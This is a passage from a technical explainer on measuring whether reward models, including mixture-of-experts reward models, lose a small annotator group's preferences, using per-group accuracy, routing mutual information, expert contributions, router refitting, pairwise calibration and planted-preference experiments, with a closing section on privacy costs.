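independent comparisons from the group. If 5% of all comparisons come from its members, a random sample has to contain about 7,700 to include that many. If only one in ten of those concerns the preference at issue, it has to contain about 77,000. Asking known members is much cheaper, but ten answers from one person carry less information than ten answers from different people. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With a ρ of 0.1, the 50 annotators who prefer blunt medical answers would have to judge about 30 pairs each.

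Checking only whether accuracy has dropped to chance (50%) takes fewer comparisons. If the true accuracy is 75%, about 30 independent comparisons give the developer an 80% chance of ruling out 50%.

### What a close overall fit can hide

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, an ICML 2026 position paper, simulates two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley-Terry model to their pooled choices. The opposed preferences cancel out, leaving the model's attribute weights close to zero. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, is 0.008 across the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. In another simulation, the ratio of within-group to overall error rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups become more different.

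Weights near zero suggest that the groups were of similar size. If one group is small, the error falls mostly on its members. In the medical example, if everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time, a single reward function predicts the reassuring answer with probability 0.86. This matches the rate across the whole population, so the error in predicting that rate is zero. However, the squared error is 0.0016 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority. The average across everyone is only 0.03, so researchers should report the error for each group separately.

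The position paper proposes that work on diverse preferences disclose four things:

- which subgroups the data contain
- what the model infers about preferences within each subgroup, and with what uncertainty
- how much about the subgroups the data leave undetermined
- how far the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture of subgroups.

The last two matter most when annotators are anonymous, because the same pooled choices could then come from many different mixes of groups. A developer who knows which annotators belong to the minority group can test the model directly.

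### Accuracy for the group, and a specialist for comparison

The simplest test needs only group members' comparisons that were held out of training. The developer counts how often the sign of the model's margin matches the member's choice.

Even this figure can understate a loss. Suppose one comparison in ten concerns directness and the groups agree on the rest. A model that ignores the minority is right about its members 90% of the time on shared questions and 10% of the time on directness, or 82% overall. The majority's figure is 90%, so the gap is only 8 points, although the model favours the wrong answer for the minority on every contested pair.

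The developer should therefore score contested pairs separately. Selecting these pairs by topic avoids circularity. If the developer instead selected the pairs where a member's choice contradicts the model, the model would be wrong on all of them by definition.

A low score on contested pairs can mean that training lost the preference, or that the group's members follow it too inconsistently for any model to predict. To tell these apart, the developer can train a specialist on the group's comparisons alone. If the specialist predicts the choices and the joint model doesn't, joint training failed to learn a preference that was in the data. Zhao and colleagues found such a loss when they trained a minority specialist for PAFO.

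This comparison is unreliable when the group is too small to train a good specialist. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF* with different minority shares. With a separate reward model for each group, the chatbot served the minority worse as the minority's share fell, and came close to parity only when that share was about 20%. The bound the paper uses for a separate model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so for a group with 5% of the data, it is about 4.5 times as large as it would be with all the data.

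If the specialist and the joint model both score 55%, the specialist may simply have had too few examples. The developer can check by training another specialist on half of the group's data. If it does clearly worse, more data would probably help. Starting from the joint model, as PAFO does, also makes better use of a few examples than starting from scratch. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly share one layer among all groups and give each group its own output weights, which raised win rates by up to 20% over separate models.

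### Whether routing depends on the group

In a mixture of experts, a developer can also check whether the router treats the group differently. This test needs group labels and the router's weights for each comparison. It measures the mutual information between group and expert:

I(G; E) = Σ p(g, e) ln [p(g, e) / (p(g) p(e))]

Here p(g, e) is group g's share of the comparisons times the average weight that expert e gets on them. *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as a training target for a skin-disease classifier with one expert per group of patients. The value is zero if both groups have the same average weights and highest if each has its own expert. If the minority group supplies 5% of the comparisons, the maximum is 0.199 nats. If the router then gives one of two experts 80% of the weight on the minority's comparisons and 10% on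 the majority's, the value is 0.062 nats, or 31% of the maximum.

Small samples produce positive values by chance. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a permutation test on whole sentences. For preferences, the developer would shuffle the group labels among annotators many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high as the real one. Shuffling individual comparisons instead would break up each annotator's record and make chance results look significant.

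Both groups also have to judge the same prompts. If the 50 judged mostly medical pairs and the 950 mostly recipes, a router that receives only the prompt would seem to distinguish the two groups when it was only distinguishing topics. Averaging over topics can also hide real differences. *Beyond Global Routing Aggregation* (2026) describes a task with two phases and two experts, where each expert does half of the work overall whether it handles one phase alone or shares both. Calculating the mutual information within each topic avoids both problems.

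But a small group can be poorly served even when routing is clearly separated. Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026), in *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, trained language models with 10.6 billion parameters on eight languages, from English with 63% of the text to Swahili with 0.85%, and compared two methods. Expert divergence learning (EDL) adds a loss term that rewards different routing for different languages. Their own method, COAX, reserves a set of experts for each language, giving small languages a larger share of the experts than of the data. During training, it slightly raises the router's scores for each language's reserved experts.

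The table gives the change in loss compared with an ordinary model, so negative numbers are improvements. The divergence equals the mutual information between language and expert for two equally common languages, averaged over all pairs of languages. Its maximum is 0.69.

| Method | Divergence | Loss, average of seven smaller languages | Loss, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 | – | – |
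| COAX | 0.0027 | −0.29% | −0.49% |
| EDL, weak | 0.03 | +0.37% | +0.67% |
| EDL, medium | 0.15 | +1.03% | +2.17% |
| EDL, strong | 0.33 | +1.02% | +3.02% |

These are single runs, but the more EDL separated the languages, the worse Swahili did. COAX helped but left the divergence almost unchanged, because its bias affects which experts are selected but is not included in the router's probabilities. So in a model that selects a few experts per input, the developer should calculate mutual information from the selected experts as well as from the probabilities.

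### Why routing weights can mislead

Routing weights show which comparisons an expert receives but not which answers it scores higher. If every expert scores the reassuring answer higher, giving the 50 their own expert doesn't change the ranking.

To capture both, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, define an expert's contribution contrast as

router weight × (expert's score for one answer − expert's score for the other)

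In a model that mixes scores, the contributions add up to the margin. In this invented example, one of the 50 is judging a medical pair, and positive numbers favour the reassuring answer:

| Expert | Weight | Expert's margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.2 | +0.14 |
| B | 0.25 | −2.0 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | +3.0 | +0.15 |
| Whole model | 1.00 | | −0.21 |

Experts A and C both score the reassuring answer higher, and A has the largest weight and C the largest margin. The model still scores the blunt answer higher because of expert B. If the developer removes B and rescales the other weights, the margin becomes +0.39 in favour of the reassuring answer.

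The researchers tested the measure on mixtures of 20 experts trained on Reddit comparisons. In a model trained for distinct routing, each expert preferred the same answer as the full model on 57.6% of the comparisons where that expert had its highest weights, not far above chance. In a model trained for distinct contributions, they agreed on 77.9% of the comparisons where the expert had its highest weights and 93.4% of those where it had its largest contributions. Part of the increase from 77.9% to 93.4% follows from the ranking itself, because a large contribution moves the margin towards the answer that expert prefers.

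Agreement can also be high because the experts have all learned nearly the same scores. Without the extra training terms, experts agreed with the model 99.8% of the time, and removing one changed only 0.02% of predictions. In the model trained for distinct contributions, removing one changed about 8%, and ranking experts by weight did slightly better than ranking them by contribution (8.3% against 7.9%).

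For the medical annotators, the developer would average each expert's contributions on contested pairs, separately for the 50 and the 950. An expert that serves the 50 should push strongly towards the blunt answer for them and much less for the 950. If the router reads only the prompt, the two averages are identical on any given pair. The developer also cannot tell from contributions whether an expert would have served the group under different weights.

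### Changing the router's weights by hand

To test whether an expert holds the blunt preference, the developer freezes the model, sets that expert's weight to a chosen value, rescales the other weights and counts how many predictions change on contested and shared pairs. If the expert holds the preference, giving that expert full weight should reverse the prediction on medical pairs and leave judgements about accuracy and clarity unchanged.

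Wang and colleagues used four weights between 0.25 and 1 in their earlier audit of reward models, and counted how many predictions changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. As a control, they also raised the weights of randomly chosen experts. In the model with the most distinct experts, even random choices changed many predictions, so a large change is not enough to show that the developer has found the right expert.

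Removing experts can likewise show where a model stores knowledge without showing how much it has. Tarun and colleagues found that disabling the four experts COAX had reserved for Swahili raised the loss on Swahili by 107%, while disabling the four experts used most for Swahili in an ordinary model raised it by 9%. Yet COAX had improved Swahili by only 0.3% to 0.6% in the same mixture of four languages, so it had concentrated the model's knowledge of Swahili in a few experts without adding much to it.

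For a single pair, trying each expert alone shows whether any weighting can favour the blunt answer, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest expert's values. But a group needs the model to be right on several kinds of pairs at once, and a combination of experts can achieve that when no single expert does, so testing experts one at a time can miss it. Suppose the correct margin is negative on a medical pair and positive on a pair about accuracy. One expert has margins of −3 and −1, and another has +1 and +3. Each is wrong about one pair, but with equal weights the margins are −1 and +1, which are both correct.

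### Recovering the preference from a few examples

Refitting the router automatically searches over all weightings of the experts. The developer keeps the experts frozen, trains the router on 10 to 50 of the group's comparisons, and tests it on others, both contested and shared. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 50 examples were enough for large gains on criteria the model had not followed. If a model has a user variable instead of a router, the developer refits that variable and replaces the routing tests with counting active units or swapping a user's choices.

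The next table gives invented but typical results for a group whose members follow their preference 90% of the time, except in the last row, where they have no stable preference.

| Outcome | Joint model, contested pairs | Specialist | Joint model after refitting the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Absorbed | 12% | 88% | 80% |
| Erased | 12% | 88% | 15% |
| Nothing to learn | 50% | 50% | 50% |

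A successful recovery doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the group's own comparisons. The experts in the audit were not trained on the criteria labels, so the distinctions they needed came from other comparisons or from the underlying language model. To test whether the group's comparisons mattered, the developer can train a second model without them and refit its router in the same way. If the second model recovers the preference equally well, the group's data made no difference to the recovery.

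Recovery may fail because the examples don't include the contested issue. If one comparison in ten concerns directness, there is a 35% chance that none of ten random examples will, so the developer should choose examples that do.

### When nobody knows who belongs to the group

Pairwise calibration, the match between a set of reward functions and the split among annotators described earlier, needs no group labels. On every pair of answers, each function in the set, or ensemble, votes for the one it scores higher. The error is the average, over all pairs, of

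(share of votes for answer A − share of annotators who prefer A)²

An ensemble of 20 equally weighted functions is calibrated on the medical pair if 19 score the reassuring answer higher and one scores the blunt answer higher. The developer needs several annotators for each pair but doesn't need to record who they were.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that the number of reward functions needed for an error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so its practical method trains each new function on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four functions were better calibrated than any single function could be, even one that always picked the majority's answer. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

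The measure is not very sensitive to rare preferences, because it squares the errors. An ensemble with no votes for the blunt answer has an error of only 0.05², or 0.0025, on the medical pair. Sampling noise is larger. If a share p of the population prefers an answer and n annotators judge the pair, noise adds p(1 − p)/n on average, which is 0.012 for a 5% preference and four annotators. The expected noise is the same for every ensemble, so the developer can still compare ensembles, but only over many pairs.

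Good calibration also doesn't show that any function represents the 50. Suppose there are 20 medical pairs, and each of the 20 functions votes for the blunt answer on only one pair, a different one for each function. Every pair then has 5% blunt votes, but no function consistently prefers blunt answers. Anonymous votes cannot rule this out. A developer who suspects a particular preference can at least check whether the blunt votes come from the same function each time.

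The paper also proves that developers can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the ensemble approximately calibrated. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude the 50. If one comparison in ten concerns directness and everyone agrees on the rest, the function that represents the 50 disagrees with a random annotator on 9.5% of comparisons, compared with 0.5% for the majority's function.

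### Planting a preference of known size

These tests can show that a preference is missing from a finished model. To find out which part of training removed it, researchers would have to vary the minority group's share of the annotations, the number of experts and the strength of load balancing separately.

Tarun and colleagues come closest to such a test, though they studied languages instead of preferences. When they raised the weight of the balancing loss from 0.001 to 0.01, the average benefit for three smaller languages shrank from 0.42% to 0.18% with COAX, and from 1.26% to 0.43% with a stronger version of it. Reserving anywhere from 2 to 32 experts for Swahili made little difference. When they stopped steering English towards its own experts, the average benefit for seven smaller languages fell from 0.29% to 0.13%. This fits the idea that a small group needs protection from the majority's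 updates. However, the router can identify a language from the text, but not an annotator.

For preferences, researchers could start from real comparisons that record who made each choice. They would pick some annotators at random and rewrite their choices on one issue, so that these annotators choose the blunter answer 90% of the time. The rest of their records would stay as they were. Researchers can apply the same rule to as many test pairs as they like, which removes the difficulty of measuring a small group. They would vary:

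- the group's share of annotators: 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%
- the number of experts: 2, 4, 8 and 20
- the balancing strength λ: 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10
- the router's input: the prompt alone, or the prompt and the annotator's identity.

With five runs of each combination, that makes 800 runs. This is affordable if the experts are single linear layers on a frozen network.

The values of λ come from the squared-deviation penalty in *PrefMoE*. The next table gives the penalty for reserving one expert for a 5% group and dividing the majority evenly among the others. If one comparison in ten concerns directness, recognising the group lowers the main loss by 0.008, as calculated earlier. The last column shows the λ at which the penalty cancels that reduction.

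| Experts | Penalty before multiplying by λ | λ that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.0064 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0 | none |

If balancing removes the preference, the group's accuracy should start to fall near these values. Testing only with and without balancing would not be enough. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) tried a range of strengths for three balancing methods in language models. The strength that gave the most even load never gave the best predictions. With two of the methods, stronger balancing did not steadily improve or worsen either load evenness or prediction quality.

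When the total number of comparisons is fixed, a group with a smaller share also has fewer comparisons. A second series of runs should therefore keep the group's comparisons constant and vary the amount of majority data. Tarun and colleagues showed why this matters when they cut English from 63% to 45% of the data and left the other texts unchanged. The smaller languages' share rose, but their loss also rose, by 2.0% on average.

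### Telling the causes apart

The researchers would run the group tests on every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. They would also record how much the model uses each expert and the margin each expert gives on contested and shared pairs. Checkpoints should be closest together at the start because the blunt-leaning expert in the earlier two-expert calculation reversed its preference within ten updates.

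| | Majority's gradients | Collapse | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of λ | The loss of the preference occurs even at λ = 0 | Worst at low λ if experts fall out of use | Occurs only as λ rises |
| Effect of more experts | Small | Small, because the extra experts are idle or redundant | The preference returns |
| Change during training | Experts stay in use and distinct, but all come to favour the reassuring answer | Experts fall out of use or become alike on all pairs | Majority comparisons move into the group's expert, and its margin then changes |
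| What restores the preference | More weight on the group's comparisons | Bringing idle experts back into use, or a penalty on similar experts | Setting λ to zero |

Two causes can operate in the same model. If accuracy for the group is highest at a middle value of λ, collapse is probably responsible for the lower accuracy at the low end and balancing at the high end. Experts that have become alike can also resemble experts that the majority's gradients have pulled to one side. Researchers need margins on shared pairs to distinguish them, because the experts in a collapsed model agree on those pairs too.

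To test the last row of the table, researchers can copy the model at a checkpoint, change one thing in one copy, and train both on the same data in the same order. Xu and colleagues used this design to study neglected experts. It could detect that removing one part of the router's training signal delayed an expert's recovery by 44 steps, when recovery took 796 steps on average. For preferences, one copy might continue with λ set to zero and another with extra weight on the group's comparisons. Researchers should also copy the model at early checkpoints, because changes made after the preference has gone may come too late.

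The runs in which the router receives only the prompt serve as a control. In these runs, mutual information between annotator group and expert should be zero, and the model should follow the majority on contested pairs. Any other result would suggest that the planted annotators judged different prompts from everyone else. Planted preferences are tidier than real ones, so a follow-up should use real annotators whose repeated comparisons show a stable preference.

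### The cost in privacy

Most of these tests require developers to record who made each choice and which group that person belongs to. A stable preference about medical answers may hint at an illness, and other preferences may reveal someone's religion or politics. In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues warn that making preference patterns easier to interpret may increase the risk of privacy leaks.

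The privacy risk is greatest for the smallest groups. Among 1,000 annotators, a 1% group has ten members, so the developer has to collect long records from each one. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, even unlimited comparisons from ten people give only as much precision as 100 independent comparisons, an interval of about plus or minus 10 points. Publishing results only for groups above a minimum size would protect these ten people but hide how the model treats them. Pairwise calibration avoids the problem because it doesn't need identities, and a planted experiment avoids it because the group membership is invented.
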